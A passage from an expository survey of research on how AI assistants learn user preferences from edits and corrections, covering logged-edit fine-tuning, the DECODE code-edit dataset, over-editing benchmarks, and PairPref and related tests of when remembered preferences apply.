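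- **A target text.** Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to write the bulleted list when it sees the article. It ignores the original draft.
- **A preference pair.** The user replaced the paragraphs with the list, so the list is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between the two.
- **A cost.** The edit distance measures how bad the draft was. A second model can learn to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning can then train the writing model to keep it low. Misra and colleagues analyzed this method mathematically but did not run it.

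For the preference pair, DPO increases

β × [log(π(edited) / π₀(edited)) − log(π(draft) / π₀(draft))]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets the scale. The model can increase this quantity by making the edited version more likely or the draft less likely.

The theory assumes that users' edits, on balance, move drafts toward one ideal for the given context. Some edits can make a draft worse, but if one text is four times as likely as another under the ideal model, users must be four times as likely to change the worse text into the better one as to do the reverse. The theory also assumes that users have at least some probability γ of turning any draft straight into the best possible response.

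Misra and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the probability distribution of the edited texts is at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution as that of the drafts, so at most a tenth of the gap remains when γ is 0.9 and at most nine-tenths when it is 0.1. SFT trains the model to copy the edited texts, so its guarantee includes an error that more data does not remove. The guarantee for DPO has no such error, because the edited text only has to be better than the draft, but it requires logs that cover a wide enough range of responses. Learning from how much users edit works best when that amount is simple to predict and the original model already produces good responses fairly often.

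Real people do seem to stop editing well short of their own ideal. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until they matched their own style. The edits moved the drafts toward each person's unaided writing, but the results were still closer in style to AI text. A model trained to reproduce them would partly learn to imitate AI drafts. But participants felt that the edited texts represented them about as well as their unaided writing did, so some may have wanted no further changes.

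Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, with hidden preferences adapted from PRELUDE. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 logged summaries or 10,000 logged emails, with another language model as the user. A *strong* user edited for every part of its preference. A *weak* user edited for a random selection of the parts each time. The test always used the strong user, for 200 rounds. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft:

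| Training method | Summaries, strong-user logs | Summaries, weak-user logs | Emails, strong-user logs | Emails, weak-user logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT learned much less about summaries from weak users, and DPO did better than SFT with weak-user logs in both tasks. But when the logs came from strong users, DPO made summaries worse than no training did. DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

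The last method keeps all three trained models and chooses one in each round. It favors models with a low average edit cost so far and gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. Across the four settings, it was at most 0.159 worse than the best method and the combined training was at most 0.161 worse, a difference too small to separate them with three runs each.

### When later users differ from those in the logs

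In the weak-user columns, the people in the logs fix less at a time than the people who use the model later. Misra and colleagues also tested a second kind of mismatch by replacing the simulated user with a different language model after training. The main pattern stayed the same. For summaries with strong-user logs, the cost was 0.18 with combined training, 0.25 with choosing among the models, and 0.85 with no training.

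In both tests, the later users had the same hidden preferences as the earlier ones and differed only in how they edited. Misra and colleagues argue that this can happen in practice, for instance when everyone works for the same organization. Neither test covers users who want different things. If the users in the logs like bullet points and a later user hates them, every trained model will have learned the wrong preference for that user. Choosing among the models won't help much, because the untrained one is not an option. The user also can't delete the learned preference, as they could delete one of CIPHER's phrases.

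### Sorting edits before learning from them

A single rewritten draft can contain both a lasting preference and a one-off fix. For example, a doctor may change paragraphs to bullet points and add today's laboratory result. CIPHER and the fine-tuning methods treat the whole rewrite as one piece of evidence, and a model trained on unsorted logs of medical notes or code can learn the one-off fixes along with the preferences.

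Jeong and colleagues split each rewrite into its smallest changes, each with a single purpose. They labeled each change by whether the model's inputs supported it and whether it reflected one clinician's taste, then undid the unsupported and the personal changes before training. They tested this on hospital discharge summaries, using edits that a language model simulated from real clinicians' summaries. Training on the unfiltered edits made three small models write more content that the patient's records did not support. Filtering largely prevented this and kept much of the improvement.

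That filter suits a model that many clinicians share. A personal assistant instead needs to learn its user's tastes and ignore one-off facts. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes roughly this approach for an agent that drafts outreach emails. A language model is first prompted to decide whether an edit concerns format and style. If the user only changed something like a date, the model must answer that there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, it describes the change and the occasion, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first writing to Jack about dates.

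The type of edit is only a rough guide to why the user made it. Under the *DoubleAgents* prompt, an assistant would learn from a user shortening an email for someone boarding a plane, because that is a change of style. It would ignore a user repeatedly moving proposed meetings from Friday to Thursday, because those are changes of date, even though the user may have a lasting preference for Thursday.

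Comparing several texts can help with the first of these mistakes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, a successor to CIPHER that learns from texts the user wrote unaided. PROSE splits each inferred description into parts, such as "use emojis", has a language model score how well relevant earlier texts support each part, and drops parts with a low average score. This removed some lessons that fit only one text, such as including personal details about characters.

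The check improved results by only 1.5% to 1.7%. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the discarded parts rarely contradicted the true preference and made little difference to the writing. Their simulated user also had a fixed preference for each kind of text, so the test contained no deliberate exceptions for the check to catch. The check might matter more with a real user, but it would still need several texts of the same kind to tell an exception from a new habit.

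## What developers change in AI-written code

Logs of real edits, unlike tests with simulated users, show what people change without being told what to want. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECODE, a dataset of 53,614 before-and-after pairs of AI-written code that 1,141 developers accepted and then worked on.

### Tracing and classifying the edits

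The data come from an extension for the code editor VS Code. It suggests a piece of code, called a *completion*, which the developer can accept. With the developer's permission, it also saves the open file whenever they pause for a second. Liang and colleagues used these saved files to follow each completion:

1. Find files from the same developer that resemble the one where they accepted the completion.
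2. Drop any version saved within ten seconds of the previous one.
3. Compare successive versions line by line to track the lines that came from the completion.
4. Discard versions that no longer resemble the completion, unless the developer removed it entirely.

This produced 5,831 edit histories, with a median of four saved versions, or *snapshots*, each. In a hand-checked sample of 125 pairs, the method found 94.7% of the edits. The last step probably excludes some of the heaviest rewrites, and the dataset has no completions that developers rejected outright. The completions came from models from 2024 and early 2025, so developers may edit the output of current models differently.

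The researchers labeled 85 snapshots by hand, settled on four types of edit, and had a language model label the remaining snapshots. The model's labels matched those of human raters on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs.

| Type of edit | Share of snapshots | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Replacing the start of a loop with a line that adds 2 to `k` and a special case for when `k` is 6 |
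| Improving quality | 14% | Adding a missing closing bracket |
| Customizing | 10% | Changing the variable `output` to `output_list` |
| Removing the completion | 9% | Deleting the lines that label a chart |

The shares add up to 89%. The labeling model could also mark a line as unchanged, which may account for the other 11%. It was told to choose the first type whenever a line was ambiguous, so the 56% may be somewhat too high.

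### Which edits suggest a lasting wish?

The special case for `k` belongs to one program. An assistant that remembered it as a preference would almost certainly be wrong everywhere else.

A developer who adds a missing bracket will want working code tomorrow too, but so will every other programmer, so there is no reason to store this as a fact about one person. If a model often leaves out brackets, its maker should fix that for everybody.

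The new variable name is the hardest to interpret. The file may already have contained a variable called `output_list`, in which case the completion used the wrong name and the edit is a one-off fix. Or the developer may prefer names that show what kind of data a variable holds, either in this project or in all their code. An assistant could rule out some explanations by checking whether `output_list` already existed.

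Most of the edits in DECODE therefore look specific to the task, but this is an inference. Liang and colleagues did not label edits as lasting or one-off, and their categories don't match that distinction. "Improving quality" covers both adding a forgotten bracket and a habit of adding comments. "Changing what the code does" includes replacing one software service with another, which a developer might do every time because their employer requires it. So the 24% of snapshots in the quality and customizing categories can't be used to estimate how many edits express lasting preferences.

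If a developer repeatedly made the same change to unrelated completions, that would be some evidence of a standing preference. But DECODE has only about five histories per developer on average, so such repeats would mostly reveal very frequent habits.

### Deleting code and leaving it alone

Developers abandoned 31% of completions within the first 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. After an initial attempt to customize the code, developers removed it in the next edit 23% of the time. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers expect AI-written code to be usable almost immediately.

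A deletion suggests that something was wrong but shows little about what the developer wanted instead. The person who deleted the chart labels may dislike labels, have added them elsewhere, or have given up on the chart. An assistant that stopped labeling charts would be right only in the first case.

Code that developers leave unchanged is as ambiguous as an unedited draft. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote almost all the code that went into the project, and 55.9% when they wrote part of that code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect better code or less careful checking.

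An assistant can respond to an ignored suggestion without inferring a lasting preference. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a developer had ignored. Developers then dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, with no change to the model. Part of this drop is automatic, since developers can't dismiss suggestions they don't see, but the approach doesn't require guessing why a developer ignored a suggestion.

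### Predicting the finished code from the first edit

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the final version of the code from the completion, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit. They left out completions that developers eventually deleted and used only the first ten minutes of each completion's history.

The real code came without tests, so the researchers could measure only how closely a prediction resembled the developer's final version. To measure correctness, they wrote 15 small Python problems based on the kinds of edits in DECODE. They scored results from 0, for undoing the developer's edit, to 1, for a fully correct result. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 0.71 and 0.69, which is too close to rank them on only 15 problems.

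In 71% of their errors, the large models undid what the developer had just done, often when the developer had left the code unfinished. They also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, despite instructions to make only the minimum necessary edits. In one problem, the developer added a comment explaining why a loop skips comparing a number with itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted the comment and rewrote the loop so that the comparison never came up. The new loop is reasonable, but the developer had only wanted to explain the old one.

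Undoing an edit in this way is an extreme form of under-generalization, since the correction doesn't last even until the end of the task. Better long-term memory wouldn't help, because the developer's edit is already in the model's context.

The researchers then fine-tuned six small models on DECODE. The best scored 0.53, well behind the best large models. But the fine-tuned models changed 1.5 lines unnecessarily, less than half as many as the large ones. They tended to rely too much on the developer's edit, and in 26% of their errors they made no further change when one was needed.

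On the 15 problems, training raised similarity to the correct answer by 0.32 for edits that customized the code and 0.30 for edits that improved its quality, but by only 0.07 for edits that changed what the code does. Liang and colleagues suggest that this last type requires understanding the code's meaning, which is harder to learn than its form. It may also depend more on the purpose of each program, which a model can't learn from other people's edits. The training data combined edits from many developers and the tests used different code, so the models could learn common habits but not one person's preferences.

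### Unnecessary changes and mistaken edits

Models also change too much when asked to fix a bug. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small errors into 400 short Python functions so that they knew the smallest possible fix for each. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a bug that required changing only one. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess change, measured as a fraction of the function's length, from 0.195 to 0.131, and slightly increased the share of fixes that worked.

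Counting changed lines can exaggerate how much agents over-edit in larger projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared successful fixes by agents using 18 models with developers' fixes. On one set of 500 tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. When Goel and colleagues removed blocks of the agents' code one at a time and reran the tests, only 11% proved unnecessary on average, about the same as for developers. On a stricter check of what the code does, the agents did slightly worse than developers.

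Having models always keep people's edits would stop them from undoing good changes, but it would also preserve people's mistakes. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong code change while an agent was fixing a bug, with a message attributing the change to the user. Across nine models, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Small helpful edits made almost no difference, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the drop.

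Tan and colleagues examined the runs in which an agent failed a task that it had solved without the user's wrong edit. The agent left the edit in place in 63.3% of these failures. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 17.2% of its failures, and was more likely to replace the edit with a wrong fix of its own.

In the 15 DECODE problems, the developer's edit is always right, and in the main SWE-Touch test it is always wrong. A model that never undid an edit would avoid the main error in the first test and fail the second. A real user's edit may also conflict with the original request because the user has changed their mind, so an agent may have to ask before deciding whether to keep the edit.

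### Guessing what a person will ask for next

Some assistants try to anticipate a person's corrections. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, EditRecBench, built from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of the 1,136 test cases stops just after the assistant has produced something, such as code or an email. A model then makes five guesses about the user's next edit request. A guess counts as correct if another language model judges that it includes every change the user asked for.

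The best of the eight models, GPT-6.1 Sol, guessed correctly in 47% of cases, and the worst in 10%. A fixed list of five popular requests, such as shortening the text or fixing the errors, was right 17% of the time.

Some requests are hard to predict because they depend on something the user has not yet mentioned. In one conversation, the assistant improved an email asking for a training session. The user then asked to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up before. GPT-6.1 Sol had a correct guess for 18% of requests that contained new information, compared with 57% of the others. The results imply that about a quarter of all requests contained new information.

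Kikuta therefore trained a second model to decide when the guesses were worth showing. At one setting, it showed GPT-6.1 Sol's guesses in 28% of cases, and at least one guess was correct in 62% of those cases. But it also hid 63% of the correct guesses.

How predictable a request is doesn't determine whether it should last. A request to fix an error in the code is easy to predict but may apply only once, while a user's first request for British spelling may come as a surprise and apply to everything they write from then on. A single request can also have a lasting part and a temporary part. The team may meet on Mondays for years, but the wish to mention the Monday meeting applies only to this email.

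EditRecBench includes only one conversation per user, so it can't show whether knowing a user's earlier corrections would improve the guesses. Those corrections might help with recurring wishes, and with facts such as the Monday meeting if the user had mentioned them before.

### Asking people whether their edit should last

The person who made an edit is usually the best judge of whether it should last, but none of the most closely related research datasets includes that person's answer. Zhou and colleagues drew coding preferences from real corrections, and two of the researchers labeled them.

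In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026), independent judges decided what an assistant should do with a user's message from a real conversation 30 days later. They marked 21 of the 36 messages for temporary use and seven as lasting. They thought the assistant should check six against an outside source and ask the user about two. The sample is small and not limited to edits, so it can't show how often edits are one-off fixes.

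Outsiders seem to find these decisions difficult. Two judges agreed on 74% of the real messages before a third settled their disagreements. Another pair had agreed on 97% of the scenarios that researchers wrote for the same benchmark. Invented examples probably make a person's intention clearer than real conversations do, so a system that does well on them may do worse with real users.

People can label their own edits while they work. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers edited AI-generated text and assigned each edit to one of seven categories. A similar study could also ask whether each edit should apply to later tasks, and to which ones. Some people won't know yet, so "not sure" should be one of the answers. The researchers could ask again when a similar task comes up.

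## Stated preferences applied too widely or too narrowly

Users can spare an assistant much of this guesswork by stating a preference. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" is clearly a lasting instruction, and it specifies a scope. The assistant can still apply it too widely, by dropping emojis from every message the user sends, or too narrowly, by continuing to put them in reports for the same boss.

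### A rule for Python questions

The emoji example comes from Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, who tried to teach a model such rules without changing the rest of its behavior. Their models are long out of date, so the scores below are history, but their way of dividing up the test questions is still useful. One of their rules asks for nothing but code in reply to specific Python coding questions. They wanted the model to treat three groups of questions differently:

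| Group | Examples | Right behavior |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | Give only code |
| Near scope | A request for C++ libraries that handle trees. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" "Can you explain relativity in a paragraph?" | Answer as before |

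*Near-scope prompts*, which share words or a topic with the rule but fall outside it, are the hardest part of the test. A model that gives bare code whenever a question mentions programming will still answer the question about Haiti normally but reply to the one about Julia with a useless snippet.

The team's method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of question to which the rule might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts of each kind. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
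2. The model answers all the prompts without knowing the rule.
3. For the in-scope prompts only, the model rewrites its answers to follow the rule.

Training then minimizes

loss = DPO(in scope) + λ₁ × SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ × SFT(near scope)

The first term teaches the rule. It uses direct preference optimization, which also appeared in the work on logged edits. Here the preferred text is the bare Queue class, and the rejected one is the original answer with its explanations. The loss for one such pair is

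−log σ( log[π(new) / π₀(new)] − log[π(old) / π₀(old)] )

where π and π₀ are again the trained and original models' probabilities, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the bare code and halves that of the explained version, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

The other two terms discourage changes to the model's earlier answers by using those answers as targets for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If training on the Python rule makes the old answer about Haiti less likely, the second term grows and counteracts the change. The third term does the same for the question about Julia. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term.

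### Following a rule without spreading it

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 rules on a small model, Mistral 7B. They wrote half the rules and had GPT-4 write the rest. The in-scope score compares each new answer with the original model's and runs from −1 (follows the rule much less well) to 1 (follows it much better). The second score averages the size of any change, in either direction, in rule-following on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so it should be zero. Simple programs scored the answers for 14 of the rules, and GPT-4 scored the others.

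| Method | Better rule-following in scope | Change outside scope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.174 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.156 |
| SFT on the rewritten answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.201 |
| The same, plus old answers outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | −0.191 |
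| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.413 |

Putting the rule in the prompt worked best where the rule applied. But it also changed behavior about three-quarters as much where the rule didn't apply, even though the prompt told the model to use the rule only where it was relevant. With C3PO, the model followed the rule somewhat less, but the unwanted change fell to less than a third.

When the model first reasoned about whether the rule applied, both scores fell by similar amounts and the difference between them hardly changed, although one would expect the reasoning to help. Stephan and colleagues did not test why. The results are consistent with the model becoming more reluctant to apply the rule anywhere, without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. If reasoning leads a small model not to use the rule for the Julia question, it may do the same for the one about backprop. The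 reasoning step seems to have raised the threshold for keeping a correction while the evidence stayed as poor as before.

DPO without the other two terms did worst, with more change outside the scope than improvement inside it. Some of the outside change may be general damage to the model's writing, since DPO also produced repetitive text in the study of logged edits. Constraining the model too tightly causes the opposite problem. When the team made the model match its old probabilities for every next word outside the scope, not just its old answers, it followed the rules much less well inside it.

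C3PO still leaves the central decision to GPT-4, which chooses the examples where the rule should apply and those where it shouldn't. Suppose the user asks why their Python loop never ends. That is a specific Python coding question, so a literal reading of the rule calls for only code, but the user probably wants an explanation. If GPT-4 puts such questions in scope, C3PO will train the model to answer them without explanations, and the user never sees the examples that caused the change.

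The method stores each rule in a small set of extra weights. In a test with ten pairs of rules, combining the weights for two rules worked almost as well as using each set alone. A designer could therefore keep one set per rule and delete a set when the user changes their mind about that rule, although the user couldn't read what the set contained.

### The same request in two situations

The limits of the Python rule depend on the question's topic, but the limits of many everyday preferences depend on circumstances. Suppose someone who likes very spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. The assistant should suggest something spicy if they are eating alone, but something mild if they are sharing a bowl with someone who reacts badly to spicy food, even though the preference and the request are the same in both cases.

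PairPref, a September 2026 benchmark by Lu and colleagues, introduced the paired scoring described earlier. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations like these two, covering 45 preferences about food, films, activities, goods, routines and social life. The circumstances that change include companions, money, time, and the user's physical or emotional state. The model also receives 15 other memories and a standing instruction to use memories when relevant without forcing them in.

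The test has two versions. In the first, the model chooses among four prewritten replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one is off topic. In the second, the model writes its own answer, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges whether the answer relies on the preference and whether it suits the situation.

Lu and colleagues report three main measures:

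- **Use** is how often the model relies on the preference. They calculate it separately for situations where the preference fits and where it does not. A written answer counts as half if it relies on the preference only implicitly.
- **Selectivity** is the first of these rates minus the second, in percentage points.
- **Pair success** is the share of pairs in which the model handles both situations correctly. In the writing version, both answers must also suit their situations.

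In one pair of situations, someone at a market stall wants advice on which coffee to buy, and the model's memory shows that they drink only single-origin coffee poured by hand. Their wristband holds enough credit for anything in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 chose among the replies, it picked a pour-over coffee in the first and the house drip coffee in the second. Use was 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, so selectivity was 100 points and the pair counted as a success.

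When Claude Opus 5 wrote its own answers, it again recommended a pour-over in the first situation. In the second, it recommended skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to a shop that makes coffee by hand. The judge scored use as 1 in both situations, so selectivity was zero. It also rated the second answer unsuitable for the situation, and the pair counted as a failure.

### Choosing well and writing badly

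The results for all eight models follow the same pattern as the coffee example. Selectivity is in points and the other figures are percentages.

| Model | Choosing: selectivity | Choosing: pair success | Writing: selectivity | Writing: preference used in both situations | Writing: pair success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
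| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9 | 14.0 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2 | 10.7 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1 | 8.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Seven of the eight models chose correctly in both situations for more than half the pairs, while random choices would succeed in one pair out of eight. But when the models wrote their own answers, none handled both situations correctly in more than 18.3% of the pairs scored. Claude Opus 5, which was the best at choosing, was among the worst at writing its own answers.

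The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the writing test has a stricter condition and leaves out some pairs. A closer comparison uses only the pairs in which a model had chosen both replies correctly. Among the pairs with usable written answers, Claude Opus 5 had chosen both replies correctly in 719. In 641 of those (89.2%), it still wrote two answers that relied on the preference. Across the eight models, this rate ranged from 71.8% to 92.2%.

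Ready-made replies help because one of them already sets the preference aside, while a model writing its own answer has to think of that option. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it, such as walking to another coffee shop, before considering whether it applies. They have not tested this explanation. They propose having a model draft one answer with the preference and one without, then choose between them.

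The choosing scores also make models look better than they are at judging when a preference applies. When Lu and colleagues removed all the memories, five models still picked the reply that matched the missing preference in 30.2% to 39.7% of the situations where it fitted, and in fewer than 3% of the others. Each of these models was still more than half as selective as it was with the preference available. The situation alone can make the matching reply reasonable. For example, a person with plenty of credit at a coffee counter can reasonably order the good coffee whether or not the assistant knows their tastes.

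A long list of memories does not seem to be the cause. The same five models chose about as well with five memories as with 16, and their pair success changed by −2 to +5 points.

### Telling the model to be careful

Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that explicitly separates whether a preference is true from whether it applies now. In the choosing test, this reduced misuse for every model. Claude Opus 5 followed the preference in 3.6% of the situations where it did not fit, down from 11.5%. But it also followed the preference less often where it did fit, in 67.6% of situations, down from 76.4%, so its selectivity stayed almost the same, at 64.0 points.

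This happened to the small Mistral model in 2024, but not to most of the models here. Selectivity rose for six of the eight models, by 13 points for Grok 4.6 and by one to five points for the other five. The instruction therefore improved the models' judgment somewhat, as well as making them more cautious.

Written answers changed less consistently. The team tested five models:

| Model | Preference used in both situations, usual prompt | With stricter prompt | Pair success, usual prompt | With stricter prompt |
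|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 54.0% | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1% | 72.5% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 84.6% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-6 Astra improved a lot, but it still failed nearly three-quarters of the pairs with the stricter prompt. Two of the models did slightly worse because of the instruction.

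Making the decision before writing looks more promising. Lu and colleagues had a classifier decide, without writing an answer, whether the preference was relevant to each situation and, separately, whether it applied. The classifier judged that the preference applied in 87.9% of the situations where it fitted and 25.2% of those where it did not, a selectivity of 62.7 points. An assistant could use such a classifier to hide a preference that doesn't apply before it starts writing. Models rarely follow a preference they haven't been given, so this would probably prevent many of the errors in the writing test. However, it would also hide the preference in about one in eight of the situations where the user wanted it, and nobody has yet tested the classifier and the writing together.

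### How far to trust the PairPref figures

GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and replies, and other models screened them, so no real user decided when a preference shouldn't apply. This hardly matters in the noodle example, since few people would order a dish their companion can't eat. The coffee example is more doubtful, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may well prefer no coffee to a cup from the urn. That person would find Claude Opus 5's "wrong" answer sensible. If many pairs are like this one, the benchmark overstates how often models misuse preferences.

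Lu and colleagues had two people check 200 pairs. Both confirmed the intended labels in 180 pairs, and both thought the labels were reversed in 16. But the team had rewritten situations in 107 of the pairs before the check, while the models were tested on the original wording. Both checkers agreed with the labels of all 93 unchanged pairs, which supports those labels but is little evidence about the original versions of the other 107. The checkers also rejected all four replies in 20 of the 400 situations, so even a perfect model might not reach 100% in the choosing test.

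No person checked the judge's verdicts on the written answers. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored every model, including the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had also helped screen the pairs. It might count an answer as relying on a preference that it matches only by coincidence. That probably explains only a small part of the result, because the average use score was between 7.5% and 16.3% when the models couldn't see the memories, compared with at least 64.7% when they could.

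The scored pairs also leave out hedged answers, such as recommending one dish for eating alone and another for company. Hedging is useful when the assistant doesn't know the situation, but here the user has just described it. Excluding hedged answers and invalid outputs removed 6% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. Even if every excluded pair had counted as a success, the best model would have handled only about 29% of all pairs correctly.

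A broader limit of PairPref is that it states the preference explicitly. A coding agent, for instance, often has to infer the rule from a correction made mid-task before it can consider where the rule applies. PairPref also assumes one preference with exceptions, but some people want different things at work and at home.

### Preferences that should have carried over

A model can also take a stated preference too literally. A user says they buy only cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products. Months later they ask for a cleaning spray, and the assistant recommends the strongest chemicals on the market. The user never mentioned cleaning products, but their concern for animals and the environment applies to those too.

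Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, built a test of such cases using 100 fictional users, each with ten original preferences and the reasons for them. A language model then inferred three more preferences for each user from reasons that several of the originals shared. One user likes street food and dislikes fine dining, prefers quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and enjoys unconventional makeup. The model inferred that this user would prefer independent films to formulaic blockbusters.

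The tested models read about 37,000 tokens of conversation history that contained only the original preferences. The fictional users never stated these preferences directly but revealed them gradually through their experiences in several conversations. The models then answered an open-ended question about either an original preference or an inferred one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers on whether they showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were helpful.

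The seven models did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. The conversations were equally indirect for both, so indirectness can't explain the whole gap. The models must also have failed to infer one preference from the other.

Guo and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to recall the user's preferences and answer accordingly. With this reminder, five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, scored higher on inferred preferences than they had on original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but did not reach their earlier scores on original preferences. So at least some models can make the inference but don't attempt it unprompted. The comparison slightly favors inferred preferences, because the reminder would probably have raised scores on original preferences too.

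This reminder pushes models in the opposite direction from the stricter prompt in PairPref. It could do no harm in this test because every question had a relevant preference behind it, so extending preferences at every opportunity was never clearly a mistake. Adding the same reminder to PairPref might well have increased the number of answers that used a preference in both situations.

The inferred preferences may also be wrong. Guo and colleagues required each one to rest on the same reason as the originals and to belong to a neighboring area of life. In their example, a user wants bullet points in work emails. The assistant may reasonably structure a meeting summary the same way, but should not conclude that the user is impatient and reply bluntly in casual chat. By that standard, films seem far removed from food, guesthouses and makeup. Many adventurous eaters like to relax with a blockbuster.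 The researchers checked by hand that each inference was reasonable, but the users are fictional and can't confirm that it is true.

Storing the reason along with the preference might reduce both kinds of error. A user may want short emails because their clients read them on a phone. That reason also applies to text messages, which the user never mentioned, but not to a contract that the client will print. A memory that holds only "prefers short emails" supports neither conclusion. Guo and colleagues included reasons in their users' preferences but did not compare models with and without those reasons.

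### Facts and other people

Sometimes a remembered belief or preference should not affect the answer. If a user once told an assistant that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space with the naked eye, the assistant should not repeat this when the user later asks whether it is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by placing a familiar but false memory before a factual question. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the false claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

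The same benchmark includes preferences that the user holds but the other people affected by a decision do not share. One user always takes the cheapest way to travel, but is now planning a trip with tired parents, one of whom has knee pain. The assistant should suggest a direct or accessible route. Given the whole conversation history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly followed the user's preference in 17% of such cases, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, did so in about 25%.

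Xiang and colleagues also told the model to use preferences only when they were relevant and not to let them override facts or the needs of the task. With the full history, this instruction improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 31.6 points on cases where a preference conflicted with evidence. But on requests that called for a personal answer, the model lost 13 to 21 points, depending on how it stored its memories. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered the average score in all four arrangements tested, by 9.9 to 27.7 points.

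Four other benchmarks test for misplaced preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* found that when a preference didn't apply, people correctly set it aside 86% of the time, while four models, including GPT-5, did so 6% to 38% of the time. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) used the 1,700 questions in *OP-Bench* to look for irrelevant, flattering or repetitive use of memory, and found that adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Lu and colleagues' BenchPreS covers style preferences, such as tone or nicknames, in formal messages across 39 combinations of recipient and task. PersistBench has 400 cases in which a memory could leak into an unrelated subject or make the model too agreeable, and another 100 in which the memory is useful, so a model that ignored all its memories would fail those 100.

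## Corrections to coding agents across tasks

A developer tells a coding agent that it has left debug files behind again and should clean them up before stopping. The word "again" suggests that the developer wants this done every time, but it's unclear whether that means in every project or only this one. The agent has to work out how widely the correction applies, store it, and act on it days later in a task where nobody mentions debug files.

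### Instruction files and the agent's own notes

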